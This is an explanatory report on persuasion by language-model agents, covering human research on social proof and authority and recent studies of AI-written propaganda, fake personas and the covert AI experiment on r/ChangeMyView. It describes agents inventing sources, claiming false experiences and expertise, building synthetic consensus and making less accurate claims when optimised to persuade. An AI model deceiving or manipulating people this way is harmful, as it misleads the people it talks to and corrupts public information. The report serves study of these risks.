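# How language-model agents persuade through consensus, popularity and authority, and the risks for public information

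## What makes a claim persuasive apart from its evidence?

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A language-model agent is a language model set up to act over several steps. Ordinary software carries out the actions in the model's output and feeds the results back to it as new text, so the agent can read a social media feed, write a post, answer the replies, vote in a poll or buy something.

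The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, define persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. This report uses the word in nearly the same wide sense, to mean changing someone's mind through any communication. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) follows a narrower tradition that counts only intentional, non-coercive influence through language or other symbols. The wide sense is more useful for software because it leaves open whether a program intends anything.

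Manipulation here means persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Scholars dispute where it begins. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter, sorts persuasion by whether it aims to educate and empower people or serves bigoted or destructive goals. A health agency that invents a statistic to get people vaccinated is manipulating them by the definition used here, but not by the chapter's test. Bypassing judgement is also a matter of degree. A doctor's white coat reassures patients who never think about it, yet few people would call it manipulative.

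### One false claim, stated four ways

In a hypothetical town of 12,000 people called Marlow Falls, a post reads, "The tap water in Marlow Falls has contained unsafe levels of lead since the treatment plant changed hands." The claim is false. The town's monthly tests show lead well below the legal limit. A reader who sees only this sentence has to judge it by the sentence itself and what they already know about the town.

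The claim that the water contains lead becomes an appeal to consensus, or social proof, when someone adds "Most residents agree that" to the front. Such an appeal presents a claim as true, or an act as right, because many others believe or do it. Another version of the post keeps the original wording but has 40,000 likes underneath. Displayed counts of likes, shares, views, votes or followers are called engagement metrics. A third version begins "Dr Elena Varga, a toxicologist, warns that". Her title and profession are an authority cue, which is a credential, institution, citation or claimed experience that signals source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy the reader takes the source to be. Authority cues can be real or invented, and the reader cannot tell from the post which kind this one is.

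The headcount, the likes and the job title are cues, which are features of a message that make it more believable without being evidence for the claim itself. A laboratory report on the water would be evidence. Even honest cues are not equally informative. Residents drink the water, but nobody can taste lead, so their agreement may rest on rumour. There are more than three times as many likes as inhabitants, so most presumably come from people who have never been to the town. A toxicologist could well know whether the claim is true, if she is real and has seen the test results.

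Whether a cue is common, whether it changes minds and whether it misleads are separate questions that are easily confused. Thousands of posts might contain the phrase "most residents agree" without changing any reader's mind. Even if a good survey had found that most residents do agree, the phrase could still leave readers with a false belief about the water.

### Why people rely on cues

The psychologist Cialdini based *Influence* on laboratory experiments and nearly three years he spent among salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers, often posing as a trainee. He concluded that most of their thousands of tactics exploit one of six principles: reciprocation (people return favours), consistency (they stick to what they have said or done), social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. *The Science of Persuasion*, on the website of his firm, Influence at Work, now lists a seventh, unity. Social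 proof covers both the appeal to consensus and the like count, while the toxicologist is an example of authority.

Cialdini regards these responses as shortcuts that people cannot do without, because nobody has the time or capacity to analyse every person, event and situation they encounter in even one day. His main illustration is the mother turkey, which looks after whatever makes the "cheep-cheep" sound of a chick. When experimenters used a string to pull a stuffed polecat, a natural enemy, towards a turkey, she attacked it. When a recorder inside the polecat played the sound, she gathered it underneath her. The turkey's rule works well outside the laboratory, where almost nothing but a chick makes that sound, but it fails when somebody else learns to imitate it.

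People have comparable rules. In an experiment by Ellen Langer that Cialdini recounts, 60 per cent of people queuing for a photocopier let a stranger with five pages go first when she simply asked. When she added that she was in a rush, 94 per cent agreed. When she instead added "because I have to make some copies", which gave them no reason to let her go first, 93 per cent still agreed. Nearly all of the increase came from the form of a reason rather than its content. The favour was small, though, so the experiment is limited evidence, and Cialdini notes that Langer also found many situations in which people respond less mechanically.

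Relying on a cue is a sensible shortcut when the cue accompanies true claims more often than false ones. A toxicology degree takes years to earn, and its holder has a reputation to lose, so a real toxicologist's warning about lead deserves more weight than a stranger's. This reasoning depends on the cue being hard to fake.

### Agreement with a group

From early in the twentieth century, psychologists told experimental subjects what a majority or an expert thought, and many apparently shifted their opinions to match. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, questioned whether those subjects had really changed their minds, and tested group pressure on a matter of plain fact. He seated one unsuspecting student in a group of students he had coached. Each had to say aloud which of three lines matched a standard line, a task on which people working alone err less than 1 per cent of the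 time. On 12 of 18 rounds, the coached students all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 subjects followed the group in 36.8 per cent of their answers on those rounds, though about a quarter of them never yielded.

In Asch's experiments, unanimity mattered far more than the size of the group. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Larger groups made little further difference, and the error rate with fifteen opponents was 31.2 per cent. When Asch gave the subject a single truthful partner, errors fell to a quarter of their former level. The error rate dropped to 9 per cent even when a dissenter gave a worse answer than the majority.

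These experiments have held up well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the line task with 210 participants at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when people were paid for correct answers. They also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and measured a conformity rate of 38 per cent. The earlier studies of payment that they review gave mixed results. In one, with 90 participants, money reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard, which is reasonable if other people are the best source available. Questions about lead in tap water are hard in this way for almost everyone.

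It is less clear how much of this conformity reflected belief. Some of Asch's subjects decided "I am wrong, they are right", while others went along to avoid spoiling his results. In a later variant, subjects who could write their answers privately conformed significantly less. Psychologists therefore distinguish informational influence, where people treat the group as a guide to the truth, from normative influence, where they want to avoid standing out. Someone reading "most residents agree" alone online feels little normative influence, so Asch's percentages are a poor predictor of the phrase's effect there.

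A group's opinion is often a good guide. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and each decides independently. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If instead one person decides and the other hundred copy, the group will be unanimous but right only 60 per cent of the time. A reader who sees only the headcount cannot tell whether the members decided independently, and the unanimous group looks more impressive. Asch likewise argued that a productive consensus requires each individual to contribute independently, out of his own experience and insight.

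### The same words from a different source

To isolate the effect of the source, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four current controversies and varied only the author or periodical named at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, for example, named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Among the students, 93.7 per cent considered Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3 per cent considered *Pravda* trustworthy.

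The students learned about as much from either kind of source, answering 84.0 per cent of quiz questions correctly after the trusted sources and 81.5 per cent after the distrusted ones. But trusted sources changed their opinions more. Hovland and Weiss took the percentage of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's position and subtracted the percentage in which it moved away. The net shift was 23.0 per cent with a trusted source and 6.6 per cent with a distrusted one. The gap was widest for the submarine article, at 36 per cent against zero. On the future of cinemas, a distrusted gossip columnist produced a slightly larger net shift than *Fortune* magazine, the trusted source.

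Four weeks later, the difference between trusted and distrusted sources had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net shifts from the original opinions of roughly 12 per cent for trusted sources and 14 per cent for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this "sleeper effect" occurs because people remember what they read for longer than they connect it with who wrote it. The delayed result is much less reliable than the immediate one, because later researchers have had trouble reproducing it and the main analysis here rests on 61 students.

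The experiment also had no version without a named source. As Hovland and Weiss acknowledged, the whole gap might come from students discounting *Pravda*, with Oppenheimer's name adding nothing. Their result therefore does not establish that attributing the claim about Marlow Falls to a toxicologist, Dr Varga, would make it more convincing than giving no source.

### Two routes to a changed mind

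By the 1970s, psychologists had found that attributing a message to an expert made it more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others and occasionally backfired. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the results depended on how much the audience thought about the message. On the "central route", people weigh the arguments against what they already know, while on the "peripheral route" they rely on a cue, such as an expert source or the number of people who agree. Real cases fall on a continuum between the two, depending on how motivated and able a person is to think about the message. Chaiken (1980) developed a parallel account that distinguishes "systematic" from "heuristic" processing.

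*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the idea with 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. Each heard a recorded proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Half were told that the exam might take effect the following year, and half that it was ten years away. The arguments were either strong (data from other universities) or weak (a friend of the author's took such an exam and now had a prestigious job). The supposed author was either a national commission under a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. In the standardised scores below, higher numbers mean more favourable views of the exam. Students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

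| | Strong arguments, expert | Strong arguments, non-expert | Weak arguments, expert | Weak arguments, non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who might have to sit the exam responded to the arguments and hardly at all to the source. The source mattered more to students the exam would not affect. They found weak arguments far more persuasive when they came from the commission than when they came from the high-school class.

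The statistical support for that difference was modest, and later work gives reason for caution about its size. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* describes a replication with 1,219 people at nine sites, which tested the related prediction that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. The prediction held under the most favourable design, but the effect was much smaller than in the original study.

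The theory suggests that, in the case of the water rumour, likes and titles will most influence distant readers who have no stake in Marlow Falls. According to Petty and Cacioppo, changes of mind based on such cues also tend to be short-lived and easy to reverse. Residents care a great deal about whether the rumour is true, but few households can measure lead in water, and people who lack the means to scrutinise a message may have to rely on cues such as source credibility.

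Arguments can act as cues, persuading people who don't follow them. Chaiken varied the number of arguments in a message, but Petty and colleagues objected that a listener who follows none of them can still notice that there are six instead of two. A long, well-organised post can impress readers in the same way.

### What an agent changes

People faked crowds and credentials long before computers, and agents mainly lower the cost. One operator can have a model write thousands of differently worded posts about the water for far less than human writers would charge, and spread them over many accounts. Each account can have a fake persona, an invented person presented as real, such as a nurse, a retired plumber or a mother of two on the east side. No post then has to claim that most residents agree, because readers seem to see them agreeing. This is synthetic consensus, a false impression of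 wide agreement created by accounts under common control. Asch's experiments cannot show whether his curve applies to comment threads, but if it does, three or four personas would produce most of the effect, as long as nobody visibly disagreed.

An agent can also tailor its case to each person, whereas a leaflet makes the same case to everyone. It can talk to a parent about children's health and to a landlord about pipes, and it can reply when somebody brings up the monthly tests. According to research that Marusich and colleagues review, tailoring a message to its reader often makes it more persuasive, though one study of single political messages found that tailored messages did no better than a good general one. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models (2025)*, covering 17,422 people, had already found that models could match human persuaders, though the results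 depended heavily on how people set up the models.

Language models can also invent sources. A citation has a regular form, with surnames, a year and a journal, and a model can fill in that form whether or not the article exists. It may invent a source by mistake or because an operator asked for one. Within seconds, it can give an invented expert such as Dr Varga a university post, a paper on lead in municipal water and a reading in micrograms per litre. To check these details, a reader needs several minutes and some idea of where to look.

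A fluent explanation can sway people even when it isn't attributed to an expert. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to judge, from a short profile, whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and some also saw a written explanation of it. The explanations made people somewhat more likely to follow the prediction, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

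## Which of these techniques do language-model agents use?

Language-model agents often support their claims by referring to outside sources, or to personal experiences that a program cannot have had. They refer to formal credentials or consensus less often. These findings come from a handful of studies published in 2026 and depend partly on how the researchers defined each technique.

In most of the studies, researchers collect messages written by models, choose a list of techniques, and have another model mark which techniques each message contains. This makes it practical to label tens of thousands of messages, but the labelling model makes mistakes. Researchers can estimate its error rate by having people label a sample of the same messages.

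### A simulated election

The largest count comes from a simulated election. *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) used a small imitation of the social network X, on which two candidates competed for the votes of 16 other agents. Each agent was assigned scores on six political topics, such as immigration and economic policy, and on five personality traits. The two candidates' scores had to be nearly opposite. Each simulated day had nine hourly rounds in which agents could read a shared feed, reply to posts and like them, and the agents kept diaries as memory. Another agent invented the news, including scandals about the leading candidate on days 4 and 8.

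Over 11 games, the agents wrote 6,692 posts and 36,345 comments. A separate model labelled these messages using a list of 25 persuasion techniques. It applied 125,254 labels, about three per message. The most common was "appeal to credibility", which it applied 18,126 times. That is 14 per cent of all labels, or about 42 per cent of messages if no message received the same label twice. Appeals to logic and emotion were the next most common, followed by vagueness and distraction. No form of social proof was in the top five.

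Bao gave the agents no incentive to use any particular technique. But an election calls for persuasion, and a scandal gives voters an obvious reason to argue about who is credible, so the ranking may reflect the setting as much as the models.

Some appeals to credibility also relied on invented sources. In some games, voters began demanding that candidates put their promises in "ink", which Bao takes to mean signed policy documents, and "no ink, no vote" became a rallying cry. The platform gave agents no way to sign or file a document, but one agent replied that the ink existed and gave a day and time for it, and another objected that ink was meaningless without document numbers. Other messages referred to outside media such as "The City Chronicle", although the agents had no ready access to outside information. The credibility label covers both invented and real sources, and a simulated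 town has few real ones to cite.

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, made the most appeals to credibility. In the six games that differed only in which models stood as candidates, it won two of its four elections, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its elections. The difference could easily be luck with so few elections, but frequent appeals to credibility did not obviously win votes. Bao acknowledges that using only a model to evaluate the messages limits how far the results generalise.

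### Advice without an instruction to persuade

People mostly use chatbots for information and advice. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examines how models persuade in that setting. The researchers turned each of 40 popular Reddit posts about mental health, marketing, politics and everyday puzzles into a one-sentence question. A model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts, and one of five models answered. In half of the 6,000 conversations, the researchers told the answering model to be persuasive.

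Without that instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique from a list of 40. "Logical appeal" was the most common, appearing in 68.9 per cent of replies. "Framing" (presenting something in a particular light) appeared in 34.3 per cent. The next most common were prompting the user to reflect, encouragement, evidence, and appeals to positive emotion. Encouragement appeared in 19.6 per cent of replies overall but 53.1 per cent of those about mental health.

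The finding that nearly every reply contains a persuasion technique is less alarming than it sounds. Under the labelling model's instructions, a step-by-step explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings counts as a logical appeal. By that standard, it is hard to answer a question without using a persuasion technique. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

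Neither authority nor social proof was among the six most common techniques, but social proof does occur in this kind of advice. In the example that opens the study, a student with depression hears that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. The number is meant to make the student feel less alone, and it would be odd to call it manipulative if it is accurate.

The individual labels are only roughly accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked up to three techniques in each reply, and Poungpeth and colleagues compared its choices with those of two expert annotators on 53 replies. Its precision was 58.3 per cent, which on the usual definition means that about four in ten of its labels matched neither expert. Despite these errors, the very common techniques probably do rank above the rare ones, but small differences between models may not be reliable.

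Of 372 highly rated human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4 per cent contained at least one technique, and only 22.6 per cent contained a logical appeal. The commenters relied more than the models did on negative emotion and on the testimony of ordinary people. Part of the gap between people and models may come from length, since a popular Reddit comment can be a single joke, while chatbots tend to write several paragraphs.

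When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, the models mostly did more of what they had already been doing. Logical appeals rose to 77.4 per cent of replies and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, but invitations for the user to reflect fell to 3.7 per cent.

Authority is easier to find in advice about religion. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a lifelong follower of one religion felt drawn to another, and asked for their thoughts. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious groups, including atheists and agnostics. Their main finding was that every model encouraged some conversions more than others. They also examined 28 answers for Cialdini's principles of influence, concentrating on the passages that human raters had found most encouraging or discouraging. Consistency appeared in 23, authority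 in 17, social proof in 9 and liking in 7. They found no reciprocity, scarcity or unity.

One of the researchers assigned these labels, and the sample of 28 answers is small. Even if it had been random, the true share of answers containing authority could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 76 per cent, and the share containing social proof from 18 to 51 per cent. Israelsen and colleagues instead chose four answers at each point on a seven-point scale from strong discouragement to strong encouragement, so 16 of the 28 were strongly worded. They suggest that in practice about one enquirer in ten might receive such an answer.

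Each label also covers quite different things. Authority included suggestions to read scripture or speak to a religious leader, which direct the user to a source but don't use it to support a claim. Social proof included reassurance that "Struggling with faith is a common experience". It also included a line from an answer to a Catholic, "Many people romanticize Buddhism", which presents what many people do as something to avoid.

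### Propaganda on request

Models told to write propaganda use a more emotional style. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) extracted a one-sentence thesis from each of 1,000 news articles on subjects such as Saudi oil exports and Brexit. They gave the theses to three models and asked for persuasive articles in the style of propaganda. A classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) identified 99 per cent of the articles by each of GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77 per cent of those by Meta's Llama 3.1.

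Four other models, GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the request. Telling GPT-4o beforehand not to produce propaganda made no real difference, but further training greatly reduced how much of it Llama produced. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so their refusals don't reliably predict what current models will do.

Jose and colleagues then counted specific techniques in the models' articles and in propaganda written by people. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group feeling) than the human writers. GPT-4o used about three times as much flag-waving and four times as many appeals to fear as the human writers did. But Llama used name-calling only about a third as often as people did and Mistral about half as often, while GPT-4o was close to the human level.

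The study did not count authority cues or appeals to consensus, so its figures do not show how often models used them. Its classifiers covered six other techniques, which Jose and colleagues chose because together they made up 75 per cent of the labelled instances in an existing collection of human-written propaganda. They later dropped one of the six, casting doubt on an opponent, because the classifier's labels agreed poorly with those of human experts.

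The classifiers also labeled one sentence at a time, sometimes on the basis of single words. Phrases such as "our state" triggered the flag-waving classifier even in a sentence about praying for earthquake victims. Text from a model that often writes "our community" could therefore seem more nationalistic than it is.

The 99 per cent rate measures how readily a model complies, and agents posting on a public site produce far less propaganda. On Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit, agents post under instructions from the people who set them up. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to label 673,127 posts. The model classified 6.3 per cent as propaganda and 1 per cent as political propaganda, although political propaganda made up 42 per cent of all political posts. Ten agents wrote 24 per cent of the political propaganda. Outsiders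 don't know what instructions those agents had, and some of the accounts may belong to people imitating agents.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Unlike these studies, a University of Zurich experiment used models to try to persuade people who had not agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it, then award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. The researchers have never named themselves publicly, but their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method and early results.

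The system filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in both of these conditions. In the "community aligned" condition, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas wrote the replies.

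For every post, the system generated 16 candidate replies. Another model then compared them in a knockout tournament to pick the one it judged most persuasive. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and an account posted the winner after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes. Because readers saw only the winning replies, the techniques in them reflect how the ranking model judged arguments as well as how the other models wrote them.

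Many of the replies used invented identities. The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) reported that accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment, the supposed writer recalled that when he was 15, a 22-year-old woman had "targeted me and several other kids".

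The draft reported that 18 per cent of personalised replies earned a delta, compared with 17 per cent of generic replies, 9 per cent of community-aligned replies and 3 per cent of top-level comments by people. If these figures are right, the profiling added almost nothing, and replies from the model trained on the forum's winning comments earned deltas about half as often as generic ones.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but discarded 583 because the posts were no longer on the forum. If people were more or less likely to delete a post after reading a convincing reply, the remaining 478 would give a distorted persuasion rate. The human baseline also included every top-level comment, however careless, while each AI reply was the best of 16. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the study had no controls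 for bots and trolls, or for how the delta system works. Some of the posters may not have been human.

The experiment had no condition in which the models argued without the invented identities. Even a sound comparison therefore could not have separated the effect of the identities from the effects of the arguments, the speed of the replies and the quality of the writing.

According to the draft, there were also no reports of users raising concerns that AI might be writing the comments. But Reddit's administrators had removed some of the accounts for breaking the site's terms before the moderators learned of the experiment. Only 13 of the more than 30 accounts were still active when the moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025.

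The strongest reaction was to the lack of consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst described taking part in research as providing a service, which means people have to know about the risks, even low ones. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, argued in the same article that the experiment had harmed the forum as a whole, because its members could no longer trust that they were talking to people.

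The researchers replied that they couldn't have run the study if they had disclosed the use of AI, that members of this forum ask for opposing arguments, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method deceives no one, but it can't show whether a reply would have changed the original poster's mind.

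The researchers' defence is much weaker for the false identities. They could have concealed that a model was writing while forbidding it to claim that it had been raped or had worked as a counsellor. That design would still have raised the problem of consent, but it would have been less deceptive and would have shown how persuasive the models' arguments were on their own.

The review process also failed. According to the moderators, the university's ethics committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. Retraction Watch later found that they had not followed the committee's recommendations either. The committee formally warned the lead researcher but initially defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The position changed after Reddit made legal demands and the data-protection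 authorities began looking at the profiling, as Swissinfo reported. A university spokesman told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish.

### How the Reddit replies claimed authority

Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, which gives an unusually direct view of how covert agents argue with real people. The archive contains more material than the draft, which described the experiment as still under way. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. They used Llama 3.3, another Meta model, to look for six kinds of authority claim, following a scheme that linguists had developed for discussions between Wikipedia editors. A comment could contain several kinds.

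| Kind of authority | What the comment refers to | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Laws, research, reports or other outside sources | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Experiential | The writer's own experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Social expectations | What a wider group believes or expects | 238 | 15.5% |
| Institutional | An organisation's position or governing authority | 99 | 6.5% |
| Credentials | Education, training or professional expertise | 59 | 3.9% |
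| Forum | The rules or norms of the forum | 2 | 0.1% |

At least 39 per cent of comments combined an outside source with claimed experience, since the two shares add up to well over 100 per cent. The trauma counsellor attracted much attention, but claims to professional expertise like hers were rare. Accounts much more often claimed only personal experience. This may be a sensible way to persuade on an anonymous forum, where readers cannot check a degree and people often argue from their own lives.

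Social expectations is the category closest to an appeal to consensus, and it appeared in fewer than one comment in six. An agent answering one person on a forum for disagreement has little reason to say that everyone agrees. A network of accounts posting about the same subject would have more use for that claim.

The table doesn't show how many of the claims were true. A model has no childhood, job or medical history, so its claims of first-person experience are false unless they happen to describe the person running the account. The label for outside sources indicates only that a comment refers to one, not whether the source exists or supports the point.

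Some of the labels seem to have been applied too loosely. Jaidka and Ahmed quote the opening words of several comments. One labelled "external" begins by saying that China and Russia have excellent rail networks, and one labelled "experiential" begins by explaining why schools give detention. Neither opening names a source or describes a personal experience, although the rest of the comment might. The researchers had two people check 400 of the labels for a separate part of the study, on cognitive biases. For the authority labels, they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme on the same forum, which supports the scheme in general but doesn't measure the error rate in these comments.

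Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the agents reversed the usual human pattern. In earlier studies of the forum, most human comments made no claim to authority, and those that did referred to personal experience more often than to outside sources. The contrast is probably too large to be just an artefact of labelling. But the human comments came from different discussions and may have been shorter, since half of the AI comments were at least 226 words long. Jaidka and Ahmed say that comparing human and AI comments within the same discussions is a priority for future work.

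The finding that 93.3 per cent of the comments disagreed with or corrected the poster is less informative, because the forum requires every top-level comment to challenge some part of the original view.

### Different lists, different results

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different lists of techniques. Suppose an agent writes, "According to a county health study, a third of homes in Marlow Falls have lead in their water." In the audit of everyday advice, this would probably count as evidence-based persuasion. In the Reddit analysis it would be external authority, and in the simulated election it might be an appeal to credibility, to logic or to both. The labels would be the same even if the county had never carried out the study.

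| Study | Authority | Consensus | Who applied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao, simulated election | Most common technique, 14% of labels | Not in the top five | A model |
| Poungpeth and colleagues, everyday advice | Not in the top six | Not in the top six | A model, tested against two experts |
| Israelsen and colleagues, religious advice | 17 of 28 answers | 9 of 28 answers | One of the researchers |
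| Jose and colleagues, requested propaganda | Not counted | Not counted | Classifiers, tested against three experts |
| Jaidka and Ahmed, Reddit | Sources in 74.8% of comments, experience in 64.7%, credentials in 3.9% | 15.5% of comments | A model, using a scheme validated elsewhere |

Studies of the same forum can give different impressions if researchers look for different techniques. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had three older models answer posts that people had written on r/ChangeMyView before 2016. They used classifiers to detect nine social functions of language, such as sharing knowledge, giving support or expressing trust in the other person. Nearly every AI reply expressed trust, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. These results suggest that models persuade by being agreeable, whereas Jaidka and Ahmed's suggest that they do so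 by citing sources and contradicting people. A single reply can do both, for example by opening with sympathy and then listing statistics.

Dönmez and Falenska also adjusted their counts for length, because a longer message is more likely to contain any given feature. Finished text is also an incomplete record of technique, because agents trying to persuade one another in a network plan to use social proof more often than they use it in their messages.

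The same study shows why a technique's frequency in model output is a poor guide to its effect. Expressions of trust were the second least common of the nine functions in human comments that had earned a delta. Sharing knowledge and pointing out similarities were more common in those comments than in human comments generally. Yet when crowdworkers compared the AI replies with successful human ones, they judged the AI reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83 per cent of cases. The expressions of trust may have helped, or the crowdworkers may have preferred the AI replies for their clarity or detail. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment like Hovland and Weiss's, which varied only the cue.

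## Do citations and claims of expertise change minds, and are they accurate?

Chatbots change more minds when they make many specific factual claims, but the methods that get them to do this have usually made the claims less accurate. There is much less evidence about citations and claimed expertise on their own. In one experiment, invented or distorted facts were more persuasive than true ones, but invented endorsements from experts had no clear advantage.

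### What made chatbots persuasive

The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference in final opinion between the two groups. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Newer models have since overtaken the most advanced ones tested, which included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

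Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random, for each conversation. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others included a technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simplest instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which campaigners listen to people's experiences and share their own.

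The researchers then had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Instructions that produced more claims also increased persuasion more, with each extra claim corresponding to about 0.3 points. Across all conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

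That is strong evidence that the instruction to use facts works, but somewhat weaker evidence that the facts themselves are the reason, because the researchers randomised the instruction and not the number of claims. A model told to focus on evidence may also sound more confident or stay closer to the subject.

Even if the number of claims is what matters, people may be learning things that bear on the question, or they may be impressed that the other side has so much to say. Petty and colleagues raised the same objection to Chaiken's experiments. Participants reported learning more in conversations with more claims, but someone who was merely impressed might also report this.

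A fact-checkable claim also differs from a citation, since "A third of the houses have lead pipes" counts as one claim whether or not the model names a source. The experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about factual detail but little about references to experts or studies.

Tailoring arguments to the listener mattered much less than using facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising arguments, including training models on people's demographic details and stated opinions, which added 0.43 points on average. Early results from r/ChangeMyView were similar, with replies based on a profile of the poster doing hardly better than generic ones.

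### Why accuracy fell

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the chatbots, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It scored 81 per cent of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The share of accurate claims was lower in the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly, from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

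Accuracy also fell when the researchers selected replies with a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Fine-tuning, or further training, on 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations raised accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
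|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling the largest Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

A simple explanation for the drop is that models run out of good facts. Any position has a limited number of true and relevant points in its favour, and a model can recall only some of them. If it is instructed or trained to supply more, it has to use weaker material, and eventually it makes things up.

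The figures for GPT-4o fit this explanation. When instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. If we round these to 25 and 10, true claims rose from about 8 to about 15 and false claims from about 2 to between 9 and 10. Roughly half of the additional claims were false, compared with less than a quarter of those it made without the instruction. Some of the difference could come from the fact-checking, since true but obscure claims are harder to confirm with a web search.

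Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, whereas the average condition produced 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. Without being told to lie, the system would therefore make nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

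### Did the false claims help?

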